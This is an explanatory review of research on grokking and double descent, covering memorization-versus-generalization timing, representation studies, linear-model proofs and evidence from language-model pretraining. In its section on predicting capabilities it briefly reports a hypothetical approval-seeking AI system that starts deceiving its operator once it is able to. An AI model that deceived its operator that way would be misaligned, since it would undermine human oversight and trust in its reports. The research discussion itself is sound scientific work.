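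A network learning division can memorize and generalize at the same time, which makes the two hard to time separately. Song and Ye therefore measured memorization time on a set of random equations that takes as much information to store as the division training set. Memorization time is the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% training accuracy on the random equations, and generalization time is the number it needs to reach 99% test accuracy on division.

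Being large enough to memorize its training set did not guarantee that a network would grok, memorizing first and generalizing later. Song and Ye estimated that their networks can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. Storing the training half of the modulo-97 table as a list takes about 30,900 bits, so roughly 39,000 parameters, or a width of about 32, should be enough. Yet networks with an estimated capacity well above what they needed still generalized with no delay.

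The delay appeared when memorizing became the faster of the two. Both times get shorter as networks grow, but memorization time falls more steeply. Song and Ye summarized their measurements with two fitted formulas, where $P$ is the number of parameters, $p$ is the prime, and $f$ is the share of the network's storage capacity that the training set would fill:

$$T_{\text{gen}} \approx 8.02\times10^{8}\; p^{-0.452}\, P^{-1.11}, \qquad T_{\text{mem}} \approx 2.94\, e^{15.5 f}$$

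For the prime 97, by these estimates, a network with 100,000 parameters takes about 1,300 epochs to memorize and 290 to generalize. With twice as many parameters, it takes about 60 epochs to memorize and 130 to generalize, so it now memorizes before it generalizes.

Song and Ye defined the start of consistent grokking as the smallest network size at which all ten runs generalized later than they fitted the training data. Across the ten primes, this size closely followed the size at which the two measured times cross, with a rank correlation of 0.988, but was typically about 32% smaller. Some correlation is expected because both sizes grow with the prime, but the crossing point predicted the start of grokking better than the prime alone or the estimated capacity alone. The test is not fully independent, because generalization time and the delay come from the same test-accuracy curves. The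 32% offset also depends on the measurement method, since scoring the random-data runs with dropout switched off would have made memorization look two to fourteen times faster.

Most of this grokking was mild. The shortest delay in ten runs was one epoch at prime 107 and width 64, and under 20 epochs at prime 139 and width 224. The delay in the best-known run by Power and colleagues was more than 10,000 epochs.

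A larger prime means a larger table and more training data, which makes memorization much slower and, in the fitted formulas, generalization slightly faster. When Song and Ye extended the formulas beyond the primes they had fitted, the memorization and generalization times stopped crossing at a prime of about 168, so no network of any size should grok consistently above it. The region of consistent grokking did shrink at larger primes, and it was absent at every size they tried for 193, 197 and 199. But they still found consistent grokking in five cases above 168, three at the prime 173 and one each at 181 and 191. When they measured both times directly at six primes from 173 to 197, the curves crossed at all six, so the formulas were wrong about where the crossing disappears.

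The absence of consistent grokking is also a weaker result than it sounds, because a single run without a delay rules a size out. At 197 and width 316, eight of the ten runs had a delay of an epoch or two. Song and Ye's tests with a smaller share of the table used for training are more persuasive. A smaller share leaves less to memorize, so grokking should return at 197, and it did at shares of 40%, 30% and 25%.

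### Test loss at a fixed time and the delay before generalizing

These measurements support Pope's premise, since larger networks both memorize and generalize sooner. But size also affects whether a network groks at all. In Song and Ye's experiments, small networks learned the general solution without memorizing first. If size affected only speed, those networks would have grokked too, just more slowly, and the ratio between memorization and generalization times would be the same at every width.

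This is a problem for Claim 2 if the claim means that patterns arrive in the same order with increasing model size as with increasing training time. The formulas for the prime 97 show why a horizontal slice can hide the problem. The values below are rough, and the two larger sizes lie outside the range of the fit.

| Parameters | Epochs to memorize | Epochs to generalize | State after 120 epochs | State after 400 epochs |
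|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,300 | 290 | Neither | Generalized |
| 200,000 | 60 | 130 | Memorized only | Generalized |
| 400,000 | 14 | 60 | Generalized | Generalized |

After 120 epochs, the three networks show model-wise grokking, because the middle-sized one has memorized but not generalized. After 400 epochs, no size is in that state. Networks somewhat below 100,000 parameters have done neither, and all the larger ones have generalized. The delay between memorizing and generalizing within each of the two larger networks doesn't depend on how long the experiment lasts. Test loss at a fixed time makes larger networks look better at generalizing, but the delay shows that they memorize before smaller ones do.

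The heatmap from Davies and colleagues therefore supports a modest version of Claim 2. With training length fixed, test loss can fall, rise and fall again as model size increases, much as it does over training time, but the heatmap does not show that enlarging a network has the same effect as training it for longer. Song and Ye's formulas also do not apply directly to those runs, which used almost no weight decay. When Song and Ye removed weight decay, they could locate both the crossing and the start of grokking for only two of six primes, and grokking began at about a quarter of the predicted size.

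The 2,600-example experiment by Huang and colleagues is harder to reconcile with Claim 2. If size and time were interchangeable, a network of width 32 should match one of width 100 given enough training. But in their account, the narrow network continues to memorize however long it trains, because memorization is its more efficient solution. A finite run can't rule out very late generalization, so settling the question would take much longer runs of the narrow networks.

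## Later evidence on a shared cause and on sudden capability gains

Claim 1 could still be right even if enlarging a network differs from training it for longer. Slow patterns that generalize well could still overtake fast ones that generalize poorly in both grokking and double descent. Test curves alone can't show whether this happens, because different mechanisms can produce similar curves. In 2026, several groups therefore measured what happens inside networks during training, or proved results about models simple enough to analyze completely.

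### Representation and readout

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, treated a network as two parts:

$$f(x) = W\,\phi(x)$$

The encoder $\phi$, which is every layer before the last, turns an input into a list of numbers called the representation. The readout $W$, the last layer, turns the representation into a score for each possible answer. In a good representation, inputs with different answers are easy to separate with a flat boundary. Chou and colleagues measured this with the critical dimension, which is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which a random projection of the representation keeps the classes separable half the time. A lower critical dimension means a better representation.

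They studied addition modulo 113, combining reorderings of five objects, and a parity task in which three of 40 inputs determine the answer. In each case, the critical dimension fell gradually from early in training. Between about 5% and 50% of the total fall, measured on test data, came before the onset of grokking. For the first two tasks, they defined onset as the point where test accuracy passes 5% of its eventual maximum. The early fall contradicts a strict version of an earlier theory, in which the network's features stay almost fixed until onset. At the low end of the range, though, about 95% of the fall came after onset, so the earlier theory is close to correct for some tasks.

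The readout fitted the training data too early. Before onset, the representation matched the labels much better on training inputs than on test inputs, so updates to the readout favored the training set. This gap peaked around the time training accuracy reached 100% and then shrank. The gap was much smaller in comparison runs that did not grok, but most of those runs had more training data, which could narrow it by itself.

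This account of grokking, in which the readout learns quickly and the encoder slowly, is close to Claim 1. Chou and colleagues' results for double descent look different. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs with 0%, 10% or 20% of the labels wrong. Double descent was absent without label noise and became more pronounced as noise increased. While test accuracy was falling, the critical dimension rose, so the representation was getting worse. The readout was also poor, since a linear probe (a new readout fitted to the frozen representation) was more accurate on correct labels than the network's own last layer.

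They conclude that double descent in this case comes from a degraded representation and a readout distorted by wrong labels, both caused by an unusual training recipe. They reach a similar conclusion about a well-known example of grokking on handwritten digits, in which other researchers had greatly enlarged the starting weights and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. The representation again got worse before test accuracy rose, and more standard training removed the delay.

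The representation gets worse before it improves in both noisy double descent and grokking on digits, but improves throughout in the arithmetic tasks, so this difference does not cleanly separate grokking from double descent. However, Chou and colleagues explain the fall in test accuracy better than the recovery. By their measure, wrong labels dominate the readout's updates during the recovery, yet test accuracy rises. Slowly learned features could be the missing part of the explanation. The probe result also fits Stephenson and Lee's experiment, in which replacing only the last layer's weights removed double descent. In both experiments, the representation contained useful information that the network's own readout was not using.

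Double descent disappears without label noise, but this is only weak evidence against a shared cause. In the pattern model, memorization lowers test accuracy only when it replaces correct answers with wrong ones. A network that memorizes a correctly labeled picture of a frog will probably call similar pictures frogs too, so memorizing such pictures should reduce test accuracy very little.

### Recovery while wrong labels stay memorized

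Kubo and colleagues argue that differences in learning speed cannot explain how a network generalizes well while still fitting wrong labels. In their largest network, which had seven fully connected layers, test loss fell from about epoch 7,000 until the end of the 100,000-epoch run, while the fit to the wrong labels improved slightly.

This objection is too strong against the pattern model. In the equations of Davies and colleagues, a pattern's predictiveness never falls, so a network keeps its memorized answers after the slow pattern has developed. However, the equations set too low a limit on the recovery. If 30% of training labels are wrong, a perfect general rule matches only 70% of them, so its maximum predictiveness is 0.7. The equations apply the same limit to the test set, even though every label there is correct. If the slow pattern is perfect and the overfitting pattern is always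 wrong on test inputs, test accuracy could never exceed 70%.

In the appendix version of their model, each pattern covers its own region of inputs, which avoids this limit. The overfitting pattern could cover only the individual mislabeled images, none of which are in the test set, while the slow pattern covers everything else. Such a network would reproduce every wrong label and still classify every test image correctly. This version is therefore consistent with what Kubo and colleagues observed, but it doesn't explain why a network would divide its inputs this way.

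Kubo and colleagues compared the network's average internal activity on correctly labeled and mislabeled images within each class. The two averages began to diverge at around epoch 1,000, most strongly in the later layers. Test images that the network classified correctly produced activity like that of correctly labeled training images, and those it misclassified produced activity like that of mislabeled ones. Part of this resemblance is unavoidable, because a frog image misclassified as a truck and a frog image that the network has learned to label as a truck must produce similar activity near the output. Separation is also not enough for recovery, since a five-layer network separated the two groups about as well but showed no double descent in a million epochs.

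They suggest that the larger network recovers because it compresses the general features into a small part of itself, leaving the rest free to memorize. Their evidence is a single neuron in the second layer that became far more active than its neighbors from about epoch 7,000. The timing fits this explanation, but the smaller networks eventually developed such neurons too, without a second descent.

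If this explanation is right, test performance recovers because memorization stops interfering with what the network had already learned. Claim 1 instead requires the network to learn a general pattern late in training. Researchers could test the two explanations by checking which test images the network classifies correctly at the end. If these are mostly images it also classified correctly around epoch 100, before it began to fit wrong labels, that would favor Kubo and colleagues' explanation. Many newly correct images would favor Claim 1.

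### Delayed generalization in linear models

Even linear models can generalize late, and proofs from 2026 identify several reasons. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that in linear regression with weight decay, weak enough decay can make the delay arbitrarily long. Some of the random starting weights don't affect predictions on the training data, so only weight decay removes them. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, found a delay without weight decay in a linear classifier. In their model, an imbalance among the examples nearest the decision boundary pushes the boundary off center, and this error fades very slowly.

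*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyzes the model closest to Claim 1, which is nearly linear. The model quickly fits the training labels with irrelevant features and only slowly learns a weak feature that always gives the right answer. The delay is longer when this feature is weaker, and the model can grok without weight decay. Together, the three proofs show that delayed generalization doesn't by itself imply a slowly learned general pattern, since in the regression case the model only has to lose weights that it started with.

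### The paper's remarks on predicting capabilities

Davies and colleagues discuss AI safety only in their conclusion and an appendix, where their argument concerns the science of deep learning in general, meaning theories of why networks work and how they change with training time, model size and data. They say this science might help predict when and how a network acquires a capability. For example, developers might want a system that can carry out a particular engineering task but cannot model humans. Or they might train a system to seek its operator's short-term approval, and want to know in advance whether it will start deceiving the operator once it can.

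They also say the same research could speed up dangerous capabilities, which they call a major drawback. They tentatively reply that people can probably build human-level AI without understanding deep learning much better, but that making it safe is harder and will likely need a more robust theory. Better understanding would then help safety somewhat more than capabilities. They call this argument "speculative" and say it may turn out to be wrong.

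The paper does not test this idea on large models. Its mathematical model also cannot predict when a capability will appear, because the time at which each pattern develops is an input to the model.

Grokking also differs from a sudden capability gain. Grokking requires a delay between fitting the training data and generalizing, whereas a sudden gain requires only rapid improvement. A network can generalize late but gradually, or improve suddenly on training and test data at the same time.

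### An arithmetic skill that appears only in larger models

Huang and colleagues made the most direct attempt to connect the two. They wanted to reproduce an emergent ability, one that larger language models have and smaller ones lack. They trained transformers on 3,000 modular additions mixed with 3,000 to 6,000 subtractions with random answers, so the networks could learn a rule for addition but could only memorize the subtractions. Different symbols marked the two operations, so their inputs never overlapped.

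A one-layer transformer of width 64 is large enough to learn addition alone. With the random subtractions added, test accuracy on addition stayed close to zero until models were about 1,570 times larger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits. The subtractions follow no general rule, so the network has to keep memorizing them, and only a much larger model has enough spare capacity to learn the addition rule as well. They compare this to language-model pretraining, in which a model has to remember many separate facts while also learning general skills such as reasoning.

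In a follow-up experiment, they gave the two tasks separate parameters, and the addition skill appeared in smaller models. This supports the idea that the tasks interfere with each other. However, the number of random subtractions had little effect on the model size at which the skill appeared. This fits the explanation less well, because doubling the amount to memorize should leave less spare capacity. The model sizes tested may have been too far apart to show a difference.

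The factor of 1,570 also needs some caution. Huang and colleagues ran each setting three times and reported the best result. Their largest model had eight layers and a width of 1,024. Since a transformer's parameter count grows roughly with the number of layers times the width squared, that model was about 2,000 times the size of the smallest, so the skill appeared near the top of the range they tested. The experiment shows that mixing tasks can make a skill appear only above a certain size, but not that this explains any particular ability in a large language model. Huang and colleagues list studying only algorithmic tasks as a limitation.

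### How sudden grokking is

Grokking often looks more sudden than it is. Pope points out that researchers usually plot training steps on a logarithmic axis, which squeezes the later steps together. In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, test accuracy climbs from about step 100,000 to nearly step 1,000,000, but the plot gives this climb only about as much width as steps 10,000 to 100,000. Pope estimates that the climb lasted for 80 to 95% of the run. He adds that grokking can be truly rapid, most often when training includes explicit regularization such as weight decay.

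The choice of measure also matters, because a network can improve for a long time before its accuracy rises. Chou and colleagues' critical dimension captures some of this earlier progress, so it could serve as a warning sign. But they did not use it to predict when accuracy would begin to rise, and the share of improvement that came before that point varied about tenfold between settings. A falling critical dimension therefore indicates that the network is making progress, but not how soon its accuracy will rise.

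### Evidence from realistic training

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar argue that neither grokking nor double descent matters much in practical training. Grokking typically occurs on small algorithmic datasets and becomes less extreme as the dataset grows. On other kinds of data, researchers have generally had to enlarge the starting weights to produce it, and attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed. Jeffares and van der Schaar still see value in studying such phenomena when doing so improves broader theories. Grokking, for example, prompted researchers to look for measures that reveal steady progress behind an apparent jump.

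Pope reached a similar view in 2023. He suspected that grokking results from moderately bad training, in which a network first memorizes and weak regularization later corrects the mistake. Developers of an advanced AI system would presumably train it better, so he saw little reason to expect findings about grokking to apply to it.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) presented opposing evidence from ten evenly spaced pretraining checkpoints of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Pretraining passes over its text about once, whereas a typical grokking experiment repeats the same examples thousands of times, so they had to redefine memorization and generalization. They counted a training text as memorized once the model's loss on it became low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they lightly trained each checkpoint to follow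 instructions and then tested it on mathematics, coding, common sense and specialist knowledge.

Li and colleagues found no single moment at which the whole model grokked. They then grouped training texts by when the model memorized them and benchmark questions by when its answers became consistently correct, and matched each group of texts with a group of questions on similar content. In the mathematics pairs they show, benchmark accuracy jumped after training loss leveled off, and the delay was longer for texts the model memorized later. They call this local grokking.

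Grouping questions by when the model starts to answer them consistently makes accuracy in each group rise sharply at that point, even if overall improvement is gradual, so the jumps are less informative than they look. The delay is a more substantial result, but it comes from comparing text prediction with answering questions about related material, which may be harder. "Memorized" also has an unusual meaning here. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, loss on a text can level off before the model has seen that text, and earlier work on grokking might have counted this as generalization.

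They also tracked which of OLMoE's components, called experts, processed each text. After loss had leveled off, the model used increasingly similar sequences of experts for different texts, and this change correlated strongly with benchmark results. Measuring this similarity could therefore be a way to monitor progress during pretraining with little computation. But almost any two quantities that change steadily over ten checkpoints will correlate, so the measure needs testing on models whose progress stalls or reverses.

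In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), researchers tracked much smaller models, with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters, on five grammatical phenomena during early pretraining. They could not apply the usual definition of grokking directly, because pretraining has no separate training and test sets for a grammatical rule. Instead, they split the test material according to the models' exposure during pretraining. Accuracy consistently became high on the part that stood in for training data before it did on the part that stood in for new data.

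This is a clearer case of delayed generalization, since both halves test the same grammatical skill. But the researchers point out that the models may have seen the relevant rule in other sentences. Any model would also probably improve sooner on material closer to its training data. To show that the delay has the same cause as grokking in arithmetic, researchers would also need evidence that the models first relied on memorized sentences and later switched to a general rule.
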